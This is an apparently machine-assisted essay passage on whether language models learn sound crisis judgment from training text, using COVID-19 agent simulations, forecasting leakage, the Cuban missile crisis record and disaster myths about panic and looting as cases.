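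An invented virus avoids the problem of memorized answers. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) describes a simulation by Williams and colleagues in which ChatGPT decided each day whether each simulated person would leave home. Prompts that described only the need to work gave no reason to stay home. When the prompts also described symptoms and the number of infections, even people without symptoms stayed home, and the outbreak was much smaller. In the prompts, reproduced in part in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), the virus is called "Catasat" and scientists are warning of a potential epidemic.

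*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) obtained the same pattern from 462 decisions by a different model, DeepSeek. In both studies, the tendency to stay home fitted the formula

log-odds of staying home = a + b s + c p + d p²,

where s is 1 if the person has symptoms and 0 otherwise, p is the share of people newly infected, and d is negative. People became more cautious as infections rose, but by less and less. The estimate of d was −0.65 in the original study and −1.77 in the later one, so the models agreed on the direction of the response but not on its strength.

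The models may have learned this caution from the millions of people who wrote about staying at home during COVID-19, or from older accounts of epidemics. A new virus spreading across a country while scientists issue warnings closely resembles early 2020, even if the virus has a different name. An invented disease with a different route of transmission would be a harder test. If it spread through drinking water, for example, a model that advised people to avoid crowds would be applying the wrong lesson.

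Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tried to hide the identity of a real epidemic from language models. They gave the models diaries of French people's daily contacts from before 2020, along with the government measures and infection figures for a given week, and asked which contacts would still take place. The models were given no dates and were told only that the disease was a febrile respiratory infection. For the first lockdown, their answers reduced average contacts from 12.67 a day to between 3.15 and 3.74, depending on the model. An estimate based on people's actual movements was 3.44.

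Mao and colleagues fed these contacts into an epidemic simulator to forecast hospital admissions, and scored the forecasts, with lower scores being better. The score was 1,298 with the disease unnamed, compared with 2,443 for a version that used recent movement data. The score with the disease unnamed changed little when the researchers also removed the country's name and replaced the infection figures with descriptions such as "high" (1,380), or when they instead named COVID-19 and gave the date (1,241).

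The model could have relied on the same training text about COVID-19 under all three prompts instead of reasoning from the situation. Every version of the prompt listed the French restrictions, and in the published example, measures had been in force for 33 weeks. Few epidemics apart from COVID-19 fit that description. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an influence from the training text, and that testing whether the method generalizes would require a truly new epidemic.

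Names matter more when the task is to recall what happened. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had models judge 2,795 claims before and after software hid the names in them. It also tested an older model whose training text predated the outcomes, to measure how much harder the claims became just from containing less information. Most of the newer model's drop in performance came from losing the cues that helped it recall the outcomes. Studies of outbreaks lack this kind of baseline. A model with training text ending in 2019 could provide one for Mao's experiment.

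### More text and less stable answers

More text about COVID-19 does not always improve models' answers about the disease. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) collected 400 answers from four models about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. All the answers it classed as highly divergent were about COVID-19, by far the most widely discussed of the four diseases. The models are several generations old, and the study attributes the result to how quickly the crisis changed.

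Quarantine advice changed in this way. Articles in Jiang and Hyland's sample mention a 14-day quarantine in February 2020, and by December they describe a 10-day version with a 1 percent remaining risk and a 7-day version with a 5 percent risk. All three appear in the record as official guidance. To use them well, a model must connect each figure to its date and to the evidence available then, and repeating the figures thousands of times does not teach it that connection. In a new outbreak, it is more useful to know that early guidance will change, which a model could learn from the sequence of articles but not from any one of them.

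Forecasting models that work with case counts instead of text give some evidence that variety in training data helps. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* that models trained on a single disease tend to fail in new outbreaks. They pretrained a model on data from many diseases, and without further training it outperformed strong alternatives on a benchmark of 17 diseases. *T-LLM* (2026) trained forecasting models on influenza and tested them on COVID-19, and did the reverse. Its method was the best in most of these tests, particularly when it used influenza data to forecast COVID-19. However, infection curves have similar shapes in many epidemics, so they probably transfer more easily than decisions about whom to vaccinate first.

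Tests of language models' decision-making have mostly used COVID-19 or epidemics like it. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), a language model repeatedly chooses how far to restrict businesses in a simulated epidemic resembling COVID-19. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) combined language models with a simulator learned from data in *EpiWorld*, which reduced simulated cumulative hospitalizations by about 16 percent on average across six models. They evaluated it only on past COVID-19 and influenza data, and the reductions depend on the simulator correctly predicting the effects of policies that no government tried. They also note that policies learned by reinforcement learning in simulated epidemics transfer poorly to other diseases or periods.

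### One pandemic and many governments

The case against relying on this text is that it describes a single pandemic, so by the effective-sample-size formula the millionth article adds almost nothing about pandemics in general. COVID-19 spread through the air, often before symptoms appeared, and was most dangerous to older people. Articles about it don't show which of these features are common to pandemics and which are specific to this virus. The 1918 influenza, which takes up a far smaller share of newspaper text, killed unusually many young adults, and a plan that protected the elderly first would have missed them. H5N1 has spread among dairy cattle and poultry in the United States, so officials must also decide how to test herds and protect farm workers, which COVID-19 seldom required.

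Governments across the world faced the same virus within a few months of one another and made different choices, such as when to close schools or whether to require masks. Davies found that by late April 2020, Americans were asking whether Sweden's more limited closures were a better model. No earlier pandemic left a comparable record, and this record lets readers compare political decisions about nearly the same disease.

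Some of the record is systematic. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which supplied the French measures for Mao's study, scores each type of restriction as

I = 100 × (v − 0.5(F − f)) / N,

where v is the strictness of the measure, N is its maximum, F is 1 if the tracker records whether the measure was regional or national, and f is 1 if it was national. Thus a measure at level 2 out of 3 scores 50 if it applies to one region and 67 if it applies nationwide. The tracker averages nine such scores into a stringency index, which makes the choices of different governments easy to compare.

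But the average hides much of what distinguishes one decision from another. Mao and colleagues simulated two alternatives to France's relaxation of its second lockdown, both with a stringency index of 74.5. Closing schools reduced contacts by 15.9 percent, while delaying the relaxation by a week reduced them by 2.9 percent. These simulated figures may be wrong, but they show why an AI model would need the details of each measure, and preferably the reasons for it, to learn from the comparison.

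The reply seems right about decisions that many governments faced repeatedly, such as how long to wait before closing schools. It is weaker about everything that the virus determined, because governments' experience with COVID-19 cannot show how to handle a disease that none of them faced. Governments also copied one another, so their choices were not independent, and English-language news covers them unevenly. About 44 percent of Davies's corpus comes from the United States.

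A retraining experiment like that of Kandpal and colleagues could test whether documents about COVID-19 teach a model about epidemics in general or mainly about that disease. These documents would be unusually easy to find and delete from a corpus, because the name "COVID-19" did not exist before 2020 and "coronavirus" was rare. Models trained with and without them could then make decisions in three invented outbreaks, of an airborne disease, a waterborne disease and a disease spread by farm animals. If the model trained with the documents did better only on the airborne disease, it would have learned mainly about COVID-19. If it did better on all three, that would suggest it had learned something about managing epidemics, such as acting before the case counts are certain.

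## The Cuban missile crisis as recorded at the time and as told afterwards

Articles about COVID-19 seldom show what ministers knew when they made their decisions, but historians have this information for a few crises. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded meetings with his advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). Writers have since retold the crisis in memoirs, histories and films.

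Welch and Blight note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that only the President, and possibly his brother Robert, the Attorney General, knew about the recordings, so the others spoke without posterity in mind. But even a recording needs interpretation. The 87 pages of transcripts from the first day in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) begin with a warning that listeners hear the same tape differently. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, transcribed the tapes of 27 October himself for Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (1987), 25 years after attending the meetings.

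### What the advisers knew on 27 October

On Saturday 27 October, five days after Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, the ExComm met at 4 p.m. with only fragments of news about that day's reconnaissance flights. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara reported that one mission had turned back with mechanical trouble, one plane was overdue and several had apparently met ground fire.

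The advisers later learned that a missile had brought down the overdue U-2. History News Network quotes the taped argument that followed. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to attack the missile site and reminded Kennedy that he had agreed to such a response several days earlier. Kennedy first wanted to find out whether Havana was claiming to have shot it down.

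The advisers were wrong about several other things. A week earlier, McNamara had reported that intelligence analysts estimated there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops in Cuba (*McNamara Says 8000 Soviet Troops in Cuba*, on the history blog JFK+50). The true number was almost 43,000, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified documents.

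American intelligence had not detected any nuclear warheads in Cuba. Planners assumed that the long-range missiles had them, and *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), a State Department document, shows that intelligence analysts still relied on that assumption on 28 October. They discounted the possibility of tactical warheads, smaller weapons for use against an invading army, but the Soviet deployment included 98 of them. Soviet troops were unloading tactical warheads from a ship in a Cuban port on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October.

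That evening, American ships and planes surrounded a Soviet submarine, B-59, which had surfaced to charge its batteries. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) has collected the accounts of surviving submariners, which differ in important details. In one version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and called for the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, saw that the Americans were signaling and calmed him down.

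### Options and time

Two days earlier, according to memoranda published by the CIA, the ExComm had considered drafts of three courses of action: an air strike, a political path and a progressively tighter economic blockade. On 27 October, the Joint Chiefs proposed air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy was considering a settlement in which the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and give up its Jupiter missiles in Turkey, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He could also wait, or retaliate against only the missile site that had fired on the U-2.

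At 9 p.m. on October 27, 1962, President Kennedy approved calling up the 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel, that the invasion plan required. He intended to destroy the anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba if anyone fired on the next day's reconnaissance planes and he knew by then how the United Nations Secretary-General's talks with the Soviets had gone. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) includes both the approval and the plan to destroy the sites.

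There was no single deadline. The planes would fly again within hours, and an invasion needed seven days of preparation. Photo analysts were estimating when each missile site would be ready, and on 26 October they had moved the date for one site by a day, probably because of heavy rain. Many people who have studied the crisis assumed that the loss of the U-2 created the urgency, but the advisers felt short of time well before they learned of it.

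The table compares the advisers' information on the evening of 27 October with what a reader can learn today.

| | What the advisers had | What later accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | A week-old estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 | Almost 43,000 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | None detected, and planners discounted them | 98, disclosed in 1992 |
| Submarine B-59 | Navy ships were tracking a submarine | It had a nuclear torpedo, and its captain may have ordered the crew to prepare it |
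| Long-range missiles | Estimates of readiness from photographs | The Soviet division could fire from all 24 launchers that day |
| How the crisis would end | Unknown | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles |

### What retelling changes

The title of Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), gives a length for the crisis that nobody could have known on 27 October, because it depends on the crisis ending peacefully the next day. The number also depends on what counts as the crisis. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days, from the arrival of the first Soviet warheads to the departure of the last ones.

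Retelling also removes reports that led nowhere. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, American intelligence had received more than 200 reports from human sources about atomic weapons or ballistic missiles in Cuba before January 1962, months before Khrushchev thought of sending any. A history that starts with the photographs of October 1962 makes the evidence look much clearer than it did to an analyst who had already seen 200 false alarms. Officials also spent time on side issues during the crisis. On the afternoon of 26 October, McNamara, Taylor and Robert Kennedy attended a meeting about the covert campaign against Cuba's government, and much of the discussion was about who was in charge. A historian has good reason to leave this out, but it took up some of the few hours these people had.

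Later accounts also give less weight to rejected options. When Taylor presented the invasion proposal on 27 October, Robert Kennedy joked, "Well, I'm surprised!", because the Joint Chiefs had been recommending an invasion for days. The National Security Archive comments that the President probably found the proposal irrelevant to the settlement he was considering. Yet he called up the reserve squadrons for an invasion that same evening. A short account can easily reduce this to generals who wanted war and a president who refused, leaving out that an invasion was a real possibility that day.

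Later accounts are usually more accurate about the facts. A good history of the crisis has to include the Soviet tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, which McNamara learned about at a conference in Havana in 1992. But a reader who knows about the warheads can see at once how dangerous an invasion would have been. Kennedy's advisers had to judge that danger without knowing about them, and later accounts rarely put the reader in the same position.

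Records from the time can mislead too. In December 1962, the submarine commanders drafted a report for Moscow that left out the incident on B-59, and the story became public only decades later. A later account can preserve the uncertainty of the time. Heitchue's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) organizes much of its history around questions policymakers were asking, such as what the ships were carrying, and puts what intelligence missed in a separate chapter at the end.

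### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Careful writers have trouble setting an outcome aside once they know it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told each of several groups that a different outcome had happened, and did not tell another group how the war ended.

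People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were about 21 percent among people not told the outcome and 38 percent among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. The stated outcome seemed more likely in hindsight whether or not it was true. It also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant, which is how histories end up leaving out false alarms.

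In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated how much they would have known. Hindsight bias is therefore hard to remove by trying to set the outcome aside, and a model trained on histories of crises is trained on the work of writers who had this bias.

### Why a known outcome spoils a test

A model trained on these histories is hard to test on the decisions of 27 October because its training text includes how the crisis ended. Forecasting research has the same problem, called outcome leakage. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several early studies that reported forecasts nearly as good as those of the best human forecasters. Some of the studies asked about events that happened before the model's training text ended, so the model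 could have memorised the answers. In others, a web search returned articles published after the event.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A model that has memorized how the crisis ended can give war a probability of 0 and get a perfect score of 0. If training rewards that forecast, the model learns to recall the outcome and gets no practice at weighing the evidence.

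Even without leakage, a single outcome is a poor guide to what people should have believed. Lee and colleagues show this by dividing a forecast into two steps. Applied to 27 October, let π be the chance that Moscow accepts Kennedy's offer, β the chance of peace if it accepts and α the chance of peace if it refuses. The chance of peace that evening is then

P = (1 − π)α + πβ.

Suppose, for illustration, that acceptance was as likely as refusal, that acceptance guaranteed peace, and that refusal left an even chance of war. Then P is 0.75. If peace follows, a forecaster who correctly said 75 percent scores 0.0625, which is worse than the 0 scored by a forecaster who was certain of peace. Over many crises with the same odds, the careful forecaster would average 0.19 and the overconfident one 0.25. But there have been too few nuclear crises to average over. Lee and colleagues conclude that when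 similar events are few, informed estimates made at the time are likely to be a better training target than the outcome.

They also discuss several remedies for leakage:

- Dynamic benchmarks ask about events that have not happened yet and score the answers later. They work well for elections and economic figures, but a benchmark for catastrophes could wait decades for its results.
- Searches can exclude documents published after the date of the question, although it is hard to guarantee that none slip through. One benchmark avoids live searches by storing an average of 20,000 earlier documents for each question.
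- Older models have not seen recent outcomes, but they are also weaker. For 1962, the training text would have to end more than sixty years ago.
- Developers can choose past events that models remember badly. Poorly documented emergencies would suit this purpose, but they are also the ones for which few records of the decisions exist.
- Counterfactual events change what happened, so that memory no longer gives the right answer. A version of 1962 in which Kennedy's advisers learned about the tactical warheads on 26 October would be one example.

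Changing the names would probably not hide the crisis from a model. A superpower that finds missiles on a nearby island is as easy to recognize as the French lockdown measures that Mao and colleagues gave their models without naming COVID-19.

Decisions are harder to score than forecasts because only the chosen option has a known outcome. Nobody knows what would have followed an air strike on 28 October. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. This is strong evidence against an invasion, but it is still a judgment. Giving credit in a test for matching Kennedy's choices would mean assuming that they were right because war did not follow, when a different choice might have been just as reasonable on the information available.

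### Asking models what to do next

One way to avoid these problems is to ask for the next action in a disaster whose outcome is not well known. *RESPONSE* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) started with photographs of real incidents such as floods, wildfires and ice storms. For each photograph, college-educated volunteers from a paid online panel identified the main problem and the missing resource, then suggested what to do immediately, after a week and after a month, in no more than 15 words each. GPT-4 turned these notes into questions. The dataset has 1,789 annotated cases, and two environmental engineers checked a sample.

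Fifty other people compared GPT-4's answers with the volunteers' answers for 100 questions in each time frame. The table shows whose advice they would rather follow, in percent.

| Time frame | GPT-4's answer | No preference | Volunteer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 37.3 | 5.9 | 56.8 |
| After a week | 58.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| After a month | 57.9 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

GPT-4 did better on recovery than on the first response. This fits the idea that models have learned general advice about rebuilding but have seen few examples of urgent decisions, though there are simpler explanations. Asked what to do immediately after a river flood disrupted transportation, GPT-4 advised seeking higher ground, which is sensible for a person at the scene but doesn't address the transportation problem. It may have misjudged who was asking. The volunteers were not emergency managers either, and their answer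 to the same question was to announce the flooding.

The 37 percent measures how often people preferred GPT-4's advice, though Diallo and colleagues describe it as GPT-4's rate of correct answers. They used a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so the percentage is unlikely to hold for current models. The pattern across time frames is worth testing again.

The questions in *RESPONSE* also leave out most of what made 27 October difficult. Each describes a known problem in one sentence, without false reports, conflicting forecasts or a colleague urging a different course, so they test whether a model can suggest a sensible next step when told what is happening. *RESPONSE* excludes disasters that people are unlikely to survive, such as nuclear explosions, and those that few people see, such as volcanic eruptions.

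Simulated crises come closer to the conditions of a real decision. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and teams of national security experts the same fictional military crisis between the United States and China. Because the crisis was invented, the models could not have seen its outcome in training. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions. The agreement suggests that models have learned something about how such decisions usually go. It does not show that either group chose well, since the experts had never faced a war between these two countries.

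### Logs, inquiries and other public records

Defenders of the abundance claim can point out that Kennedy's recordings are public and that models can train on the transcripts as they can on any other text. The Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) lets anyone listen to a meeting of 27 October. The National Security Archive has published thousands of pages of declassified American documents on the crisis, some of which describe rejected options at length. The State Department's *October 1962* lists a ten-page plan for a single limited strike on the missile sites and another paper on a blockade. Its *October 27, 1962* lists notes from that day's meetings of the Joint Chiefs. A model trained on this material would have much of the context for the decisions.

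A model may not be able to learn from all of these records. Many are scans of typed pages, and the software that converts scans into text makes mistakes. In one copy of the CIA's collection, the word "invasion" appears as "mvaalon" in a sentence about preparing for one, and much of the surrounding paragraph is nonsense. The usual quality filters would probably reject such a page. Developers could convert the scans again with better software, but this would cost money.

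Other records of the missile crisis are not public. In 2012, the National Security Archive reported that hundreds of documents from one Defense Department collection remained closed, along with a major State Department collection and most of the Air Force's operational files. The Navy may have destroyed some of its intelligence summaries. If so much was still unavailable fifty years after one of the most closely studied crises in history, less famous crises have probably left even thinner public records.

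For natural disasters, the largest collections are official reports. PreventionWeb, a library run by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, has more than 80,000 documents. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to search 10,000 of them for disasters with an identifiable type, date and place. The search found at least one in 1,913 documents, or 19 percent. At the same rate, the whole library would have about 15,000 such documents. But the 10,000 were not a random sample, and the search covered only the first 12,000 characters of each, so it could miss case studies near the end of a long report.

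Several of these reports may cover the same disaster. The most common years were 2011, 2010 and 2004, the years of the Japan earthquake, the Haiti earthquake and the Indian Ocean tsunami. Earthquakes and tsunamis made up 34 percent of the extracted records, compared with 7 percent for drought and 2 percent for heat. Almost 99 percent of the documents were in English.

Andreozzi and colleagues extracted each disaster's type, date, place and impacts, but not who made decisions or what they knew. No one appears to have counted how many public reports contain this information. Some reports are designed to record decisions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with a university emergency team that writes an after-action report on every major event, covering its preparations, what it did and what failed. Hospitals, fire services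 and city governments produce similar reports but probably keep most of them internal. A developer who wanted more data on decisions could ask for them.

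## Panic and looting: disaster myths in news text and in language models

Records of disasters seldom show what officials knew, but they contain many descriptions of how ordinary people behaved, some of them wrong. The main disaster myths are that crowds panic, that looting is widespread and that victims are too dazed to help themselves. An official who expects panic may delay a flood warning until the forecast is certain, and people then lose hours in which they could have left. A language model that learned the myths from its training text might recommend the same delay.

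### What field researchers find

Since the end of the Second World War, social scientists have studied how people behave in disasters. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli wrote that this research contradicts several myths, including that antisocial behavior is widespread and that victims are passive. *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center, concludes that looting and violent crime are rare in the emergency period, at least in urbanized, industrialized Western countries.

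Fear is common in disasters, but panic is an unreasoning terror, often with mass flight. *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023) describes a consensus among researchers that panic is rare even in deadly crowd accidents and does not spread from person to person. Researchers have often documented people helping one another in such accidents.

Emergency workers believe disaster myths about as much as the public does. In early 2024, for *Unraveling myths*, Alkalai Tavori and Adini asked 516 Israeli police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff and 504 members of the public how much they agreed with 25 statements, 19 of them myths. The table gives the share who agreed strongly or very strongly.

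| Belief | First responders | Public | Field finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic is common | 90.1% | 83.7% | Most people behave rationally |
| People flee the area in large numbers | 82.9% | 81.3% | People usually converge on the area, and few survivors leave |
| Evacuees behave selfishly | 81.0% | 80.8% | Most people consider others' needs |
| Disaster leaves people disoriented | 73.8% | 76.2% | Even in the worst cases, only 15 to 30% are passive or dazed |
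| Looting is common | 53.1% | 52.6% | Looting is rare, with exceptions |

The average respondent agreed with 13 of the 19 myths, and training or experience made little difference. The survey took place less than four months after the attack of 7 October 2023, which may have affected the answers. Most of the statements were false, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would also appear misinformed.

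Looting does sometimes follow disasters. Hurricane Hugo struck places from the Caribbean to North Carolina in 1989, but only the island of St. Croix had significant looting, according to *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters*, a review of three disasters. The review attributes the looting to the destruction of more than 90 percent of the island's homes and infrastructure, ineffective local officials, and crime and class inequality that were already high. Quarantelli also studied the island and gave the same reasons.

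Some criminologists and sociologists think that disaster research has understated looting and other crime. Kelly Frailing describes cooperation as the usual response to a disaster, but adds that looting, sexual assault, domestic violence and fraud also occur. Older theory held that widespread looting happens in riots, when groups are in conflict, and not in disasters, when people share a purpose. Van Brown (2019) argues in *Conflict or consensus?* that there is evidence of widespread looting in certain disasters, and that the looters, like rioters, are motivated by a belief that they have no other way to voice their grievances.

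*Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters*, a systematic review by Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari, began with 2,467 records and ended with 8 studies. It grouped the findings under socioeconomic status, social capital (the ties and trust within a community), the media, and prevention. Eight studies are too few to establish how often looting happens, but the reviewers still advise governments to include it in disaster plans. The evidence supports the claim that looting is rare in most of the disasters researchers have studied, and more likely where services have collapsed and trust was already low.

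### "Stampede" and "panic" in the news

Feliciani and colleagues collected 372 English-language reports from 26 news outlets, covering 188 crowd accidents between 1900 and 2019. They counted how many reports used each word and how often it appeared overall. "Panic" was among the ten most common words only from 1900 to 1979, when it ranked tenth by number of reports. "Stampede" was always in the top two from 1980 onward. It appeared in 336 of the 372 reports (90 percent), based on the sum of the study's counts for four regions.

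The word "stampede" implies panic, so counting "panic" alone would greatly understate how much news text contains the myth that crowds panic in disasters. Dictionaries define a stampede as the headlong flight of frightened animals. In many deadly crowd accidents, though, people are packed too tightly to run. Waves of pressure pass through the crowd, some people fall, others fall on top of them, and those underneath suffocate. Calling such an accident a stampede suggests that the victims caused it by panicking, when the cause may have been a narrow exit or too many tickets sold.

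Headlines have also become more frightening. A small language model trained to detect emotions classified 50 percent of the headlines from 1900 to 1979 as expressing fear, compared with 79 percent of those from 2015 to 2019. The sample contains few reports from the earlier period, and the text of the articles changed much less than the headlines.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and news outlets repeated stories of murder and rape among the people sheltering in the Superdome stadium. Journalists later could not confirm most of the stories. Research cited by Alkalai Tavori and Adini found that such misconceptions affected the aid survivors received and made their situation worse. However, Frailing and a colleague did find a pattern of looting when they compared burglary rates in the month before the flood with those in the month after. A corpus contains the original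 stories, the corrections and the burglary study, and a model has to learn that the corrections apply to the murder and rape stories, not to the looting.

Scholarly papers repeat the myth as well as correcting it. Feliciani and colleagues link the growing use of "panic" in research on crowds to an influential simulation paper published in 2000. Some recent papers on language models start from similar premises. *When Cognitive Graphs Meet LLMs* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states that the spread of panic often does more harm than the physical damage. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) calls human behavior in disasters irrational, although the behavior it lists includes helping neighbors and family members.

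### Crowds of simulated people

In some recent simulations, a language model decides how each person in a crowd reacts. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, placed 24 simulated people in a building with two exits. About every three seconds, the program gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, a description of one person's personality and what that person could see, hear and remember. The model returned the person's new emotional state and outward behavior, such as a scream, a gesture or an offer of help.

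In one experiment, Durupinar simulated a crowd that heard an ambiguous alarm, with nobody panicking at the start. The experiment varied only the crowd's average neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and distressed) on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 runs at each level. An assessment counted as panic if the model rated the emotion as unpleasant (below 0 on a scale from −1 to 1) and agitated (above 0.35 on a similar scale). The percentages are shares of all the model's assessments, not of the people.

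| Average neuroticism | Panic by emotional state | Any outward sign of alarm | Screaming or gasping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 70% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% | 88% |

In the calm runs, at 0.3, the crowd mostly treated the alarm as routine. The share of assessments that counted as panic grew from 1 percent at the start to 37 percent near the end, but Durupinar describes the emotion as slight unease. The cutoff for panic is low enough to include a worried person walking calmly to the exit. The outward signs of panic include fleeing, which is sensible in a fire. Screaming is the least ambiguous measure, and it ranged from almost absent to almost constant, depending on the personality in the prompt.

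In another experiment, with average neuroticism at 0.5 and one panicking person in the crowd, 77 percent of the others' assessments counted as panic. Replacing four ordinary people with calm, organized ones lowered the share only to 69 percent, even though the calm ones called out reassurance almost constantly. Contagion on this scale contradicts the field research. But Durupinar acknowledges that some influence between neighbors is built in, because the program describes their behavior in every prompt. Nobody has yet checked the simulation against data from real crowds.

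The results also depend on the model. Durupinar put four panicking simulated people at one end of a long line, and with Gemini the alarm spread in every run. With GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, none of the other people panicked in 20 runs. GPT-4o mini had toned down the four people's panic so much that their neighbors saw almost nothing alarming.

In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss with 120 billion weights to simulate 600 office workers during a fire, 100 for each of six personality profiles. Each worker received up to five increasingly serious alerts and had to evacuate, continue working or panic. Most of the neurotic workers panicked, while all the conscientious and neutral workers evacuated. Only about 20 percent of the extraverted workers left. One who stayed could see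 thick smoke and flames but explained that he did not want to lose his progress.

The 100 workers in each profile had the same list of adjectives, and the researchers set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so 100 identical evacuations are closer to one observation than to 100.

### Why a prompted personality hides the default

None of these figures shows how often a model expects people to panic when no one has described their personalities. The panic rate for a mixed crowd is roughly

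P = Σ w_k p_k,

where p_k is the rate for people with personality k and w_k is their share of the crowd. The model supplies p_k, but the researcher chooses w_k. With Durupinar's first measure, a crowd made up entirely of the calmest group would give 30 percent, and equal numbers from the three groups would give about 68 percent, ignoring any effect that the groups have on one another. The researcher could obtain any figure from 30 to 92 percent by choosing the mixture.

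The prompts also nearly determine the answer. Calzolari and colleagues described their neurotic workers as "anxious", "impulsive" and "emotionally unstable" and offered panic as one of three choices. In a second experiment, evacuating workers met panicking colleagues and decided whether to help. The conscientious workers always refused, but their prompt also described them as "unkind", "selfish" and "uncooperative". At most, such results show which behavior a model associates with a personality.

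The neutral profile comes closest to a default. It includes the adjectives for both ends of every trait, so it describes each worker as both anxious and calm. These workers evacuated and always helped their panicking colleagues, as field research would predict. But Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the choice to evacuate may come from post-training. If so, it is weak evidence of how the model expects a crowd to behave.

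In a test of single assessments, Durupinar removed the personality description. Gemini still responded to a clear alarm with strong negative emotion, so the alarm alone was enough to produce fear. But the test measured one person's feelings, and a frightened person may still behave sensibly.

### Comparing stated beliefs with simulated behavior

Neither simulation measured its model's stated beliefs about disasters. Alkalai Tavori and Adini's questionnaire would be a natural starting point for this, though it is unclear whether anyone has given a similar one to a language model. A useful test would measure a model's stated beliefs separately from the behavior it simulates, because a model could reject a myth when asked about it and still reproduce it in a story.

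To measure the model's stated beliefs, researchers would give it all 25 statements many times, with different wording and in several languages. They would include a reversed version of each statement, such as "Most people stay calm enough to act sensibly", to detect a tendency to agree with whatever it is told. They would also ask for numerical estimates, such as the share of people in a burning theater who would push others aside to escape.

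To test behavior, the same model would simulate that theater with no personalities in the prompt and no list of permitted actions. Human coders who did not know the study's purpose would count how many simulated people pushed others aside, helped someone or froze. If the model, when asked, estimated that 5 percent of people would push others aside, but 60 percent of its simulated people did so, the 55-point difference would show that it could state the research finding without applying it.

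A third part would test the model's advice, where a myth could do harm. In the Israeli survey, 62 percent of first responders and 58 percent of the public agreed that giving people minimal information reduces panic. Researchers could ask the model to help a duty officer decide whether to issue a flood warning when the forecast is uncertain, then see whether it recommended waiting and gave panic as a reason.

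Defenders of abundant data can reply that the corpus also contains corrections. Studies of disaster myths state the myths and then refute them, and many are freely available online. Wikipedia editors have also revised their wording. Feliciani and colleagues compared 68 Wikipedia pages about crowd accidents before and after a crush killed 159 people in the Itaewon district of Seoul in October 2022. Within seven months, editors had changed "stampede" to "crush" ten times and to "surge" three times. These edits may matter despite their small number, because quality filters tend to keep encyclopedia articles and discard news.

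A current model would very likely answer "Is mass panic common in disasters?" correctly, because researchers and journalists often ask similar questions before explaining that it is not. There is less reason to expect accuracy when a prompt describes smoke filling a crowded theater, since that resembles news reports and thrillers much more than sociology. Among the Israeli first responders, 85 percent agreed that disasters strengthen solidarity and 90 percent agreed that panic is common. Models might also hold both ideas, although nobody has shown that they do.

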